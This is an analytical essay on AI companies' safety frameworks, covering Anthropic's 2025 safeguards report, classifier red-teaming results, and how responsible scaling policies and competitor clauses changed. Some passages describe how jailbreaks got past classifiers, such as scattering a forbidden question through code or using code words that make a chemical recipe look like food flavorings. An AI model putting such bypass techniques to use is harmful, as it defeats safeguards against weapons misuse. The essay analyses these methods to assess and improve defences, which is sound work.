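The 2025 safeguards report is the fullest published attempt to show that a particular set of safeguards is good enough. Anthropic begins by conceding that the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". It therefore interprets the ASL-3 standard as a requirement to find the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them.

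Anthropic acknowledges that others might read the standard more strictly, as requiring the company to block unlikely paths too, or to stop every attack. It rejects these readings because the policy requires quick repairs after a jailbreak, which implies that some jailbreaks will succeed, and because the policy calls for proportionate measures. Both points are fair as interpretation, but the choice of reading largely determines the conclusion, since a significant obstacle can still leave too much risk if the risk was high enough to start with.

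Anthropic expects an attacker to need weeks or months of help and dozens of answers, based on the expert advice that also shaped its classifier guards. A novice might instead get a good plan in a short session and carry it out alone. Anthropic had no confident view on how likely that was, and provisionally left such attacks out of its main analysis. It thinks the safeguards reduce this risk too, but is less sure of it.

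An attacker who needs sustained help from a model must have a universal jailbreak, and the easiest way to get one is to look online. In 2025, anyone could find universal jailbreaks online for most AI models that lacked classifier guards. Anthropic considers this the most likely path to catastrophe.

Anthropic tested how hard its safeguards were to defeat, though some of the tests used earlier and larger classifiers than the ones it deployed. It also ran a small trial to find out how much a successful jailbreak would help someone plan to acquire an infectious virus. Twenty-four people with science backgrounds but no experience in biology each wrote such a plan. One group had only internet search, one had a model without safeguards, and one had a model with safeguards and a known jailbreak. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak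 group did no better than the internet-only group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems.

This encouraging result suggests that bypassing the safeguards may not restore the model's full usefulness. But the trial had only eight people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Anthropic warns against assuming that every jailbreak degrades a model this much.

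Besides running its bug bounty, Anthropic hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It can often adjust its classifiers to block one within 1 to 10 days, although a more fundamental flaw could take weeks or months to fix. It therefore expects that a highly effective public jailbreak will generally be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less".

This figure, the most specific in the argument, is a judgment. Anthropic does not calculate it from observed rates of jailbreak discovery and repair, which it could hardly have known before the release. The figure would allow 36 to 73 days a year with a working jailbreak. Scattered days would be of little use to someone who needs months of help, but five weeks in a row might be enough. Quick repairs should keep these periods short, provided Anthropic learns of the jailbreaks.

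An attacker could also get help without a public jailbreak. Anthropic considers someone who:

- finds a private jailbreak
- buys one
- exploits a trusted user's exemption
- steals the model's weights
- uses a copy that another thief has distributed
- pieces the answer together from innocent-looking questions.

Anthropic gives a reason for thinking each of these routes is unlikely. For instance, a jailbreak sold on the black market would have to stay hidden from everyone who might report it for the bounty. These reasons are plausible, but Anthropic does not estimate the chance of any route or the combined chance of all of them, and several unlikely routes can add up to a considerable risk.

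Anthropic concludes that it has met the standard because effective jailbreaks are now much harder to develop or obtain. The evidence that jailbreaks are harder is fairly good. But Anthropic has no estimate of the risk before or after the safeguards, so its conclusion that the remaining risk is low enough depends on how it interprets the standard.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a model without safeguards would have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling a certain catastrophe. The company adds safeguards that stop nine in ten attempts, and the attempts that get through are as dangerous as before. The residual risk is then:

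1/1,000 × (1 − 0.9) = 1/10,000

If the company has set a limit of 1 in 100,000, it cannot release the model, because the remaining risk is ten times that limit. The safeguards would have to stop 99 in 100 attempts. If the company had only promised that its safeguards would stop at least nine in ten attempts, it could release the same model with the same safeguards.

Suppose a competitor already sells an equally capable model with no safeguards, which carries the full risk of 1 in 1,000. Most attackers would presumably choose the competitor's model, because it is easier to misuse. If they all do, the new release adds almost nothing. If the new model attracts entirely different attackers, it raises the total risk from 10 to about 11 in 10,000. A company that considers only marginal risk might reasonably accept either result, even though its own model's absolute risk is ten times the limit.

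This reasoning has some merit, since holding the model back would protect very few people. But if ten companies each added a separate risk of 1 in 10,000, together they would add about 1 in 1,000, and each could truthfully call its own contribution small. The answer also depends on what the competitor does next. If the competitor installs equally good safeguards, its risk falls to 1 in 10,000, and the new model may account for half of the total. The company would have to repeat its assessment and might no longer be able to justify a model its customers relied on. OpenAI goes further and allows itself to lower its own safeguard requirements in response to a competitor's release, under certain conditions.

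So far we have assumed that each attacker tries once and gives up, but real attackers can try again and share what works. If each try has an independent one in ten chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in *n* tries is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes one half at the seventh try.

| What the attackers do | Share who get through | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Try once | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
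| Try seven times | 52% | About 1 in 1,900 |
| Keep trying, while the company bans half of them after each failure | 18% | About 1 in 5,500 |
| Try once, on random days, when a public jailbreak defeats the safeguards one day in ten | 19% | About 1 in 5,300 |
| Wait for a day when the jailbreak works | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Safeguards that stop nine in ten attempts in a test could therefore leave almost any risk between the original 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, depending on how attackers behave. The bans help a great deal, which is a good reason to judge monitoring and filters together. If attackers can wait, the safeguards delay the harm without making it less likely. This is why Anthropic's expectation that attackers need sustained help is important. If attackers do need it, getting past the safeguards on a single day would not be enough.

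### Whether to state a number

A critic who had worked on AI standards objected in 2023 that responsible scaling policies, which were then new, had no risk limits. In ordinary risk management, an organization first decides how much harm it will tolerate and how likely that harm may be. It then estimates its risks and reduces them until they are within those limits. Responsible scaling policies started from dangerous capabilities instead, with no estimate of how much risk those capabilities created and no definition of how much was too much.

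The critic's complaint was partly about accountability. Anthropic's first policy described some dangers as "unlikely", which could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. If one of them happened, outsiders could not tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky. The capability thresholds had a similar problem. One example of a dangerous capability that METR had suggested was being able to guide most people with a life sciences degree through making a biological weapon. The critic asked whether a model that could guide only 10 percent of them would be acceptable. A company can't answer that without knowing what level of risk it is trying to avoid.

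The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made a similar criticism and suggested figures. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* surveys the limits used for other hazards that could kill at least 1,000 people, which was Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe. The maximum tolerable rates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year, and the rates considered broadly acceptable are generally about a hundred times lower. IAPS tentatively proposed that Anthropic set its ASL-3 threshold in the broadly acceptable range and its ASL-4 threshold in the maximum tolerable range. It thought Anthropic's thresholds at the time probably allowed more risk than that.

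The hypothetical model above, with its residual risk of 1 in 10,000, would only just meet the most lenient of these limits. The strictest limit is a million times lower, so a company could not settle the question by copying a number from another industry. IAPS also wanted companies to state how much probability a model adds to the baseline, rather than the percentage by which it raises the baseline. Doubling a risk of 1 in a billion is trivial compared with doubling a risk of 1 in 1,000.

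Anthropic's statement that the risk can't be quantified is in effect a reply to this criticism, though it does not mention the critics. There is no record of catastrophes caused with AI models to calculate a rate from, and nobody knows how many people would try to cause one. The 2023 critic had expected this answer, and pointed out that nuclear engineers began estimating the chance of severe accidents before they had many accidents to count. But those engineers understood reactors far better than developers understand their models, and a faulty valve, unlike a person misusing a model, does not look for new ways to cause harm.

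Still, the lack of statistics is a better reason for giving a wide range than for giving no estimate. Anthropic had no statistics when it predicted how often jailbreaks would be available, but the prediction is useful because later experience can prove it wrong. It could also have given rough ranges for other parts of the argument, such as the chance that a novice succeeds with help. Incentives seem to me a more serious problem, since a company that may release a model only if its risk estimate is below a certain limit has a reason to arrive at a lower estimate.

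For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society in September and October 2024. The respondents generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds.

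Respondents had no settled view on whether thresholds should be numerical values or ranges, and 32.2 percent neither agreed nor disagreed that they should, the largest neutral share for any of the survey's 98 statements. They agreed that a threshold needs a justification, but not on how to justify a particular one. They tended to oppose having a single threshold for unacceptable risk, rating it −0.67 on average on a scale from −2 to 2, and generally preferred different types of threshold for different purposes. The survey did not ask directly whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues note that this may have made them seem more desirable.

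The respondents also disagreed by sector about whether companies should derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which is close to what the 2023 critic wanted. People outside the private sector leaned in favor, averaging 0.70, while those in the private sector averaged −0.08. Only about a fifth of the respondents worked in the private sector, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Such a rule would require companies to produce the risk estimates. Private-sector respondents may be less supportive because they know how hard that is, or because they would prefer not to have a limit.

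## Whether the commitments brought safeguards forward

Supporters of if-then commitments hope that making safeguards a condition of release will get them built sooner. A company that has publicly promised not to release a model without a certain safeguard has a reason to finish the safeguard before the model is ready, since otherwise it must delay the release or openly break its promise. Such a promise is a forcing function, meaning a requirement that makes an organization do work it would otherwise postpone. In February 2026 Anthropic said one of its original hopes for its policy was that staff would treat important safeguards as requirements for launching and training models, and would therefore make faster progress on them.

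A policy brought a safeguard forward only if the safeguard would have come later without it. Anthropic put classifier guards on its models in May 2025. If it would otherwise have done so in early 2026, its policy brought them forward by most of a year. If it would have done so in May 2025 anyway, the policy brought nothing forward, however good the guards are. A policy can also delay a model's release until the safeguard exists, but that doesn't make the safeguard arrive any earlier.

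### What could show an effect

Nobody can observe the same company both with and without its policy, so the evidence has to be indirect. Several kinds would help:

- People who worked there can say why they did the work and what they think would have happened otherwise.
- Documents from the time can name the policy as the reason. Hindsight affects these less than it affects memories.
- Safeguards that a company's policy required may have advanced faster than similar ones it did not require.
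- Companies with policies may have built safeguards earlier than companies without them.

The last comparison is the hardest to make. Few leading developers could serve as a control group, because most, including Meta and xAI, had signed the Seoul commitments. Several companies' models also became worryingly good at biology within a few months of each other. If those companies all added safeguards then, they may have been responding to the danger rather than following their policies.

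### Karnofsky's account of Anthropic

The most detailed testimony comes from Karnofsky, who in February 2026 published his own assessment of what Anthropic's policy had achieved. He began advising the company on the policy about a year after Anthropic adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025.

Karnofsky helped develop if-then commitments and also led the rewrite that removed Anthropic's commitment to pause, so he has an interest in finding that the commitments worked but the discarded parts did not. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His account is most convincing where it runs against these interests, for example where he takes some of the blame for an emphasis he now doubts.

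Karnofsky calls the policy's effect on jailbreaks a partial success. He believes Anthropic's models became harder to jailbreak, on the topics the classifiers cover, than they would have been without the policy or something very much like it. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy pressured them to.

He gives as much credit to coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve the model, and keep them reliable and cheap to run as those systems changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on exemptions, and make sure that partners selling access to Claude used the same safeguards. These people worked in different departments, had other priorities, and didn't all agree on what was dangerous. If each department had done only what it thought worthwhile, protection would probably have been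 weak, since an attacker needs only one gap. The policy gave them a single public goal backed by the leadership, and the Responsible Scaling Officer took part in the many decisions that affected it.

The 2025 safeguards report added some pressure of the same kind. When someone proposed changing the guards or exempting a customer, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update.

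This mechanism is believable, and Karnofsky saw much of it firsthand, but he has to guess what Anthropic would have done without the policy. The leaders who adopted it already cared about weapons risks and might have ordered the same work anyway.

He is also unsure whether the work was worth the effort. Strong protection on a few topics takes effort that could have gone into moderate protection on many, and he does not put novices making chemical or biological weapons in the highest-stakes category of AI risk. The policy may therefore have sped up a safeguard that was not the best use of the company's time.

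Karnofsky finds the results for security mixed. The policy prompted a concerted effort across Anthropic, much of which went into a handful of measures, above all limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. He approves of the company building up its capacity for security work and considers the data limits a reasonable bet. But he worries that Anthropic neglected routine improvements that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. He accepts responsibility for having emphasized theft of model weights in the past.

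Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some believed it meant that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorized access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others believed the standard did not cover such employees. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably meets this easier version even without the data limits.

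People at Anthropic generally understood ASL-4, the next level, to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps resisting jailbreaks by them too. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would need these protections within two years. Karnofsky thought the only plausible ways to achieve them by then were to pause development, possibly for years, or to prioritize security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND that says stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

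The urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky attributes this to the difficulty of the target. Its vagueness may also have mattered, because Anthropic had left the safeguards for ASL-4 and above largely undefined, which made it hard to work toward them quickly.

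### What the classifiers achieved

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) state in a footnote to *Constitutional Classifiers* that they did the jailbreak research as part of Anthropic's commitments under its policy. They published the paper in January 2025, four months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifier guards. The footnote doesn't prove that the research would otherwise have come later, but Anthropic was giving the policy as a reason well before anyone had to defend the policy's record.

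The study covers two systems. Anthropic built the first to be hard to break and invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. Full success required a single strategy that produced all ten answers with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports. None met this standard, though nine succeeded on more than six questions. But the system refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

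For the second system, which covered only chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues used smaller classifiers and greatly expanded the list of harmless topics. According to Anthropic, jailbreaks in automated tests worked 86 percent of the time against a model with ordinary refusal training and 4.4 percent of the time once the classifiers were added. Computing costs rose by 23.7 percent and refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, though the increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions. People had spent thousands of hours trying and failing to break the first system, which was not practical to run, but they had not tested the second as extensively.

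In February 2025 Anthropic put a demonstration version of its classifiers online for a week and invited security experts to try to bypass them (The Decoder, 2025). Anthropic has since said that participants in a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further weaknesses. The first generation of classifiers checked questions and answers separately. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through computer code and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in code words, so that a recipe for a dangerous chemical seemed to be about food flavorings. These tricks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one such attack and 49 percent under another. The gap between the two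 results worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find methods that did less damage to the model's abilities.

They then tried three new designs:

- An exchange classifier reads each answer together with the question.
- A two-stage system has a small classifier check everything and pass about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one.
- The production system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the main model generates anyway. The probe costs almost nothing to run and passes on about 5.5 percent of the traffic.

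Red-teamers attacked all of these systems. A serious vulnerability was an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost, first generation = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
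| Production | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are too small to rank it above the two-stage system. Red-teamers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the production system, and fewer than two would be expected at the two-stage system's rate. The improvement over the first generation is better supported. Red-teamers found 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems combined, compared with about 19 expected at the first generation's rate. Even this comparison is rough, because the researchers changed the questions and the bounty between rounds. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

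Anthropic describes the 0.05 percent refusal rate as an 87 percent drop from the original system, comparing it with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 study. But the first-generation system in the later study had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent, so most of the drop came before the new designs.

The fall in computing cost is much larger, and commercial pressure probably explains much of it. The policy gave Anthropic a reason to run classifiers on a model it sold. Once it did, it risked losing customers whenever the classifiers blocked a harmless question, and it had to pay for the computing power they used, which gave it a reason to make them cheaper.

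### When other companies added similar safeguards

OpenAI deployed a biological safeguard before Anthropic activated ASL-3. In April 2025 it released o3 and o4-mini with what CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* calls a reasoning monitor. The monitor detects prompts about dangerous materials and has the model withhold harmful advice. OpenAI had determined that neither model reached its High threshold, so its framework did not require the full safeguards.

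| Date in 2025 | Company and model | Safeguard | Had the company's threshold been met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | Monitor for biological and chemical threats | No |
| May | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Classifier guards | Not established, but not ruled out |
| July | OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | Two-tier monitor on all traffic | Not established, but treated as met |
| August | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Filters, usage monitoring and account bans | Not established; early-warning alert only |
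| August | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Same level of safeguards as ChatGPT Agent | Not established, but treated as met |

The April release is consistent with the claim even though OpenAI acted before its policy required it to, because OpenAI gave the approaching threshold as its reason. It expected its models to cross the threshold soon and was investing more in safeguards to prepare. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that running early versions of the safeguards on models such as o3 had helped the company improve its technical systems and fix problems in human review. If the commitments work as a forcing function, they should produce this kind of early work, as they apparently did at Anthropic.

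OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that classifying ChatGPT Agent as High triggered extra safeguards. The classification probably made existing protection more complete, because OpenAI says the safeguards built on more than a year of work on biological and chemical risks. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second-tier monitor caught only 84 percent of the dangerous content, and about 35 percent of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI took the same precautionary approach with GPT-5 a few weeks later.

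Anthropic says its policy encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards, and that some of them have built classifiers like its own. The first claim is plausible, since both OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within months of Anthropic's. The dates give less support to the idea that OpenAI copied Anthropic's classifiers. OpenAI's monitor appeared about three months after Anthropic's first classifier study, but work on it had begun by mid-2024. OpenAI also had a two-tier system in service in July 2025, six months before Anthropic published its own two-stage design, and Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's system as related work.

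An alert from tests under Google DeepMind's own framework prompted the company to add safeguards to Deep Think, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). This is fairly direct evidence that the framework affected when the safeguards went into service. But the framework gave the company no reason to improve security at that point, because its security already met the level required for this threshold.

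Security is also harder for outsiders to compare. In June 2025, a month after Anthropic announced controls on outgoing data, OpenAI listed similar controls among its protections. But a commentary titled *ChatGPT Agent* points out that OpenAI did not say whether it had put its own High security controls in place.

Legal requirements probably did not prompt the first safeguards. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but these rules did not yet apply when OpenAI and Anthropic acted in April and May 2025. The rules also cover frameworks rather than particular classifiers. Companies may still have acted partly because they expected regulation, which would be hard to tell from the dates.

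Commercial need explains some filters better than others. MediaPost reports that Microsoft and Meta introduced general defenses against jailbreaks in 2024, which hackers quickly bypassed and the companies then repaired. A company might build these because its customers want chatbots that work as intended. Blocking detailed questions about viruses uses computing power and annoys biologists, so a company has less commercial reason to do it unless it is worried about a disaster or has made the block a condition of selling the model.

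Anthropic's safeguards against hacking, which its 2026 policy did not cover, came almost a year after its classifiers for biological weapons. This is consistent with the policy having sped up the safeguards it covered, though the danger from hacking also became serious later. But once Anthropic had publicly made safeguards against hacking a condition of releasing a Mythos-class model to everyone, it had them ready within about two months. This condition seems to have worked well without a formal threshold.

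The evidence that commitments brought safeguards forward is therefore reasonably good for Anthropic's classifiers, where the testimony, the 2025 footnote and the timing agree. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the policies probably influenced when the safeguards went into service, but the dates can't show how much later the companies would have acted without the policies.

### Ambitious but achievable targets

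Karnofsky concludes from the three cases at Anthropic that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that missing a target would delay a company's next model by six months, and that the company is deciding whether to assign another team to the work. With these invented figures, the team makes the most difference to the middle target:

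| Target | Chance of success without the team | Chance with the team | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 100% | 5 points |
| Ambitious but achievable | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Nearly impossible | 0% | 1% | 1 point |

The penalty is the same in every row, but in the last row extra work hardly changes the company's chance of avoiding it. A harsher penalty would help only a little, and would give the company more reason to argue that the requirement did not apply.

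Anthropic set its original targets by a different method. It considered each danger and asked what protection would make the risk low. This establishes how much protection the world needs, but not whether a company can provide it in time. Karnofsky says he had expected companies to object to targets they could not meet, and had thought that some targets that looked impossible might prove achievable. He had also expected the policies to be easy to revise. In 2024 he compared if-then commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and keeps improving. He did not foresee that people would come to treat Anthropic's policy as a firm promise.

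He also thinks the threat of a pause created less pressure than people assume. Most of the pressure, in his view, came from everyone at Anthropic knowing that the leadership had publicly committed to a goal, so anyone who endangered it would meet resistance. If he is right, a company can keep much of the benefit by setting public goals without threatening to stop development. Anthropic's new goals, which it calls "ambitious, yet achievable", depend on this.

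When a company chooses targets it can reach, meeting one shows that it did something difficult, but the remaining risk may still be too high. The company also decides for itself what is achievable, and it has an interest in underestimating that.

The jailbreak work, Karnofsky's best example, does not fit his lesson neatly. Anthropic derived this target, like the others, from the level of safety it wanted, and Karnofsky says only that it turned out to be achievable. The first system that withstood thousands of hours of attack refused almost half of ordinary requests. If Anthropic had limited itself in 2023 to goals it was confident of reaching, it might not have chosen this one.

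## What happens when the required safeguards are not ready

A condition on release protects people only if a company holds back a model that fails it. A company with a finished model and unfinished safeguards has at least five options:

- delay the model until the safeguards are ready
- release it to fewer users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, though its policy did not require this
- conclude that the model has not reached the threshold
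- invoke an escape clause because of what competitors are doing
- rewrite the rule.

Delay and limited release reduce the danger but cost the company sales. The other three options let it keep selling, and outsiders learn something different from each. If the company finds the model is below the threshold, the public hears that there is little to worry about. If it invokes an escape clause, it may have to admit that the overall risk is high. If it rewrites the rule, critics can compare the old text with the new, but the company has not broken any rule in force.

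### Anthropic's pause commitment before 2026

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause, with one narrow exception. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". An example would be a clearly bad actor building models so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, where AI could help with the defense. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments.

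Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. This did not require a bad actor or an emergency. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. The announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, still described a "core commitment" not to train or deploy models without safeguards that kept risks at acceptable levels.

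Version 2.2 (May 2025) set the same conditions for storing a model as for deploying it. As written, this meant Anthropic could not finish a dangerous model and store it while waiting for the safeguards to be ready.

The same version relaxed one requirement on May 14, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. It excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, where the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Karnofsky says staff had disagreed about how to read the requirement, and the change settled the question in favor of the easier reading. Anthropic argued that large-scale weapons misuse was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable, and Anthropic published the change, but the company relaxed the requirement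 just before it had to declare that it met the standard.

### What version 3.0 removed and what it kept

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

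Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare the new policy with the old.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are missing | No training or deployment until risks are acceptable | Delay promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Expected of Anthropic at higher thresholds, though never clearly defined | A recommendation for the whole industry |
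| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must argue that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No such threshold |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |

The two remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that could dramatically accelerate research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar,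 but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong requirements and could lower them if it found that a competitor lacked equivalent safeguards. Under the new one, it starts with weaker requirements and raises them if it has good evidence about competitors. Companies reveal little about unreleased models, so such evidence is hard to get. When Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing, it can now continue, whereas the old policy required it to wait.

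Some of Anthropic's promises do not depend on what competitors do. Anthropic must keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. It must also keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, protect staff who report violations, and pay for a yearly outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. Williams and Freund point out that the text does not make clear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not keep these promises.

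Two kinds of document partly replace the pause. In a Risk Report, published every three to six months, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose the risk anyway, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists what Anthropic calls public goals, rather than "hard commitments", for security, safeguards and related work. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of these goals by launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal study of how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

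These documents provide more information than the old policy did, but a bad result in one does not stop a release. Even if a Risk Report concluded that the danger was high, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could still release the model, with approval from the board and the trust where the policy requires it.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and none of these versions restored the general commitment to pause.

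| Version | Date in 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2 | Clarifies the threshold for automated research, and states that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside review |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Revises the threshold for automated research again, and changes which staff see full Risk Reports |

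Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where it has not promised to pause. Anthropic could comply with this by considering a pause and deciding against it.

The May revision came two weeks before the release of Fable 5, which Anthropic judged, with much less confidence than before, to be below this threshold. Under the old wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to make weapons far more damaging than Covid-19. Under the new wording, it must be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise have to recruit, but the weapon need only be about as damaging as Covid-19. It is therefore hard to say whether the revision made the threshold easier or harder to cross.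 Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it had in mind.

Little depended on the result, because at this threshold Anthropic plans to extend protections as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and it blocked most biology requests on Fable 5 anyway. But when a company redefines a threshold two weeks before a close decision, outsiders have more difficulty checking that decision.

### The competitor clauses of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

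Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. These were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added such a provision to their frameworks in 2025.

| Framework | When the clause applies | What the company may do | Conditions |
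|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this | Adjust its required safeguards | Find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer |
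| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Decide not to adopt its own | None in the clause |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Other public models have similar capabilities and weaker security | Adjust its recommended security levels | None in the clause |

OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions. It requires confirmed facts about a competitor, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a forecast. It also limits how far OpenAI can reduce its safeguards, but only relative to the competitor's. If the competitor has almost none, OpenAI could stay "more protective" with very few.

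Google DeepMind's clause is looser, but it had narrowed by September 2025. Under the earlier version, whether the company adopted its protocols as a whole depended partly on other companies. The later version mainly concerns security, although Google DeepMind also says some mitigations are worth much less to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply these clauses reliably. A company would have to establish that a competitor's model is dangerous, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk. In May 2025, Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it would know less about a competitor's model. Competitors also keep some safeguards confidential, so a company may underestimate how many they have.

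Even with perfect information, a second unprotected model can add to the risk. An attacker may not know about the first model, may find it hard to switch, or may combine the two. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, and other risks, such as a model escaping human control, add up across models.

Williams and colleagues also fear that such clauses let the least responsible company set the standard for everyone. Standards could fall suddenly, if one company's defection leads several others to relax theirs at once, or so gradually that nobody notices.

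### Pressure on the threshold decision

Suppose that a company would lose an amount *C* by declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. It would lose *L* if it said nothing and the model later proved to be over the line. If the chance that the model is over the line is *p*, silence costs the company *pL* on average, and declaring is cheaper only when

*p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose *L* is $10 billion. If the safeguards are ready and declaring costs $1 billion, the company does better to declare once it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model is over the line. If declaring means a long pause that costs $8 billion, it does better to wait until it is 80 percent sure. If the pause would cost more than $10 billion, the company does better not to declare, even if it is certain the model is over the line. These figures are invented, and *L* includes only the company's own losses, not the harm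 to everyone else.

The consequences of crossing a threshold can influence how people judge test results, even if nobody lies. Results near a threshold are often ambiguous, and people who know what would follow from a finding may ask for one more experiment or give more weight to the reassuring evidence. The more disruptive those consequences are, the stronger the pressure to say that a model has not crossed the threshold, so a strict commitment can produce less warning than a mild one.

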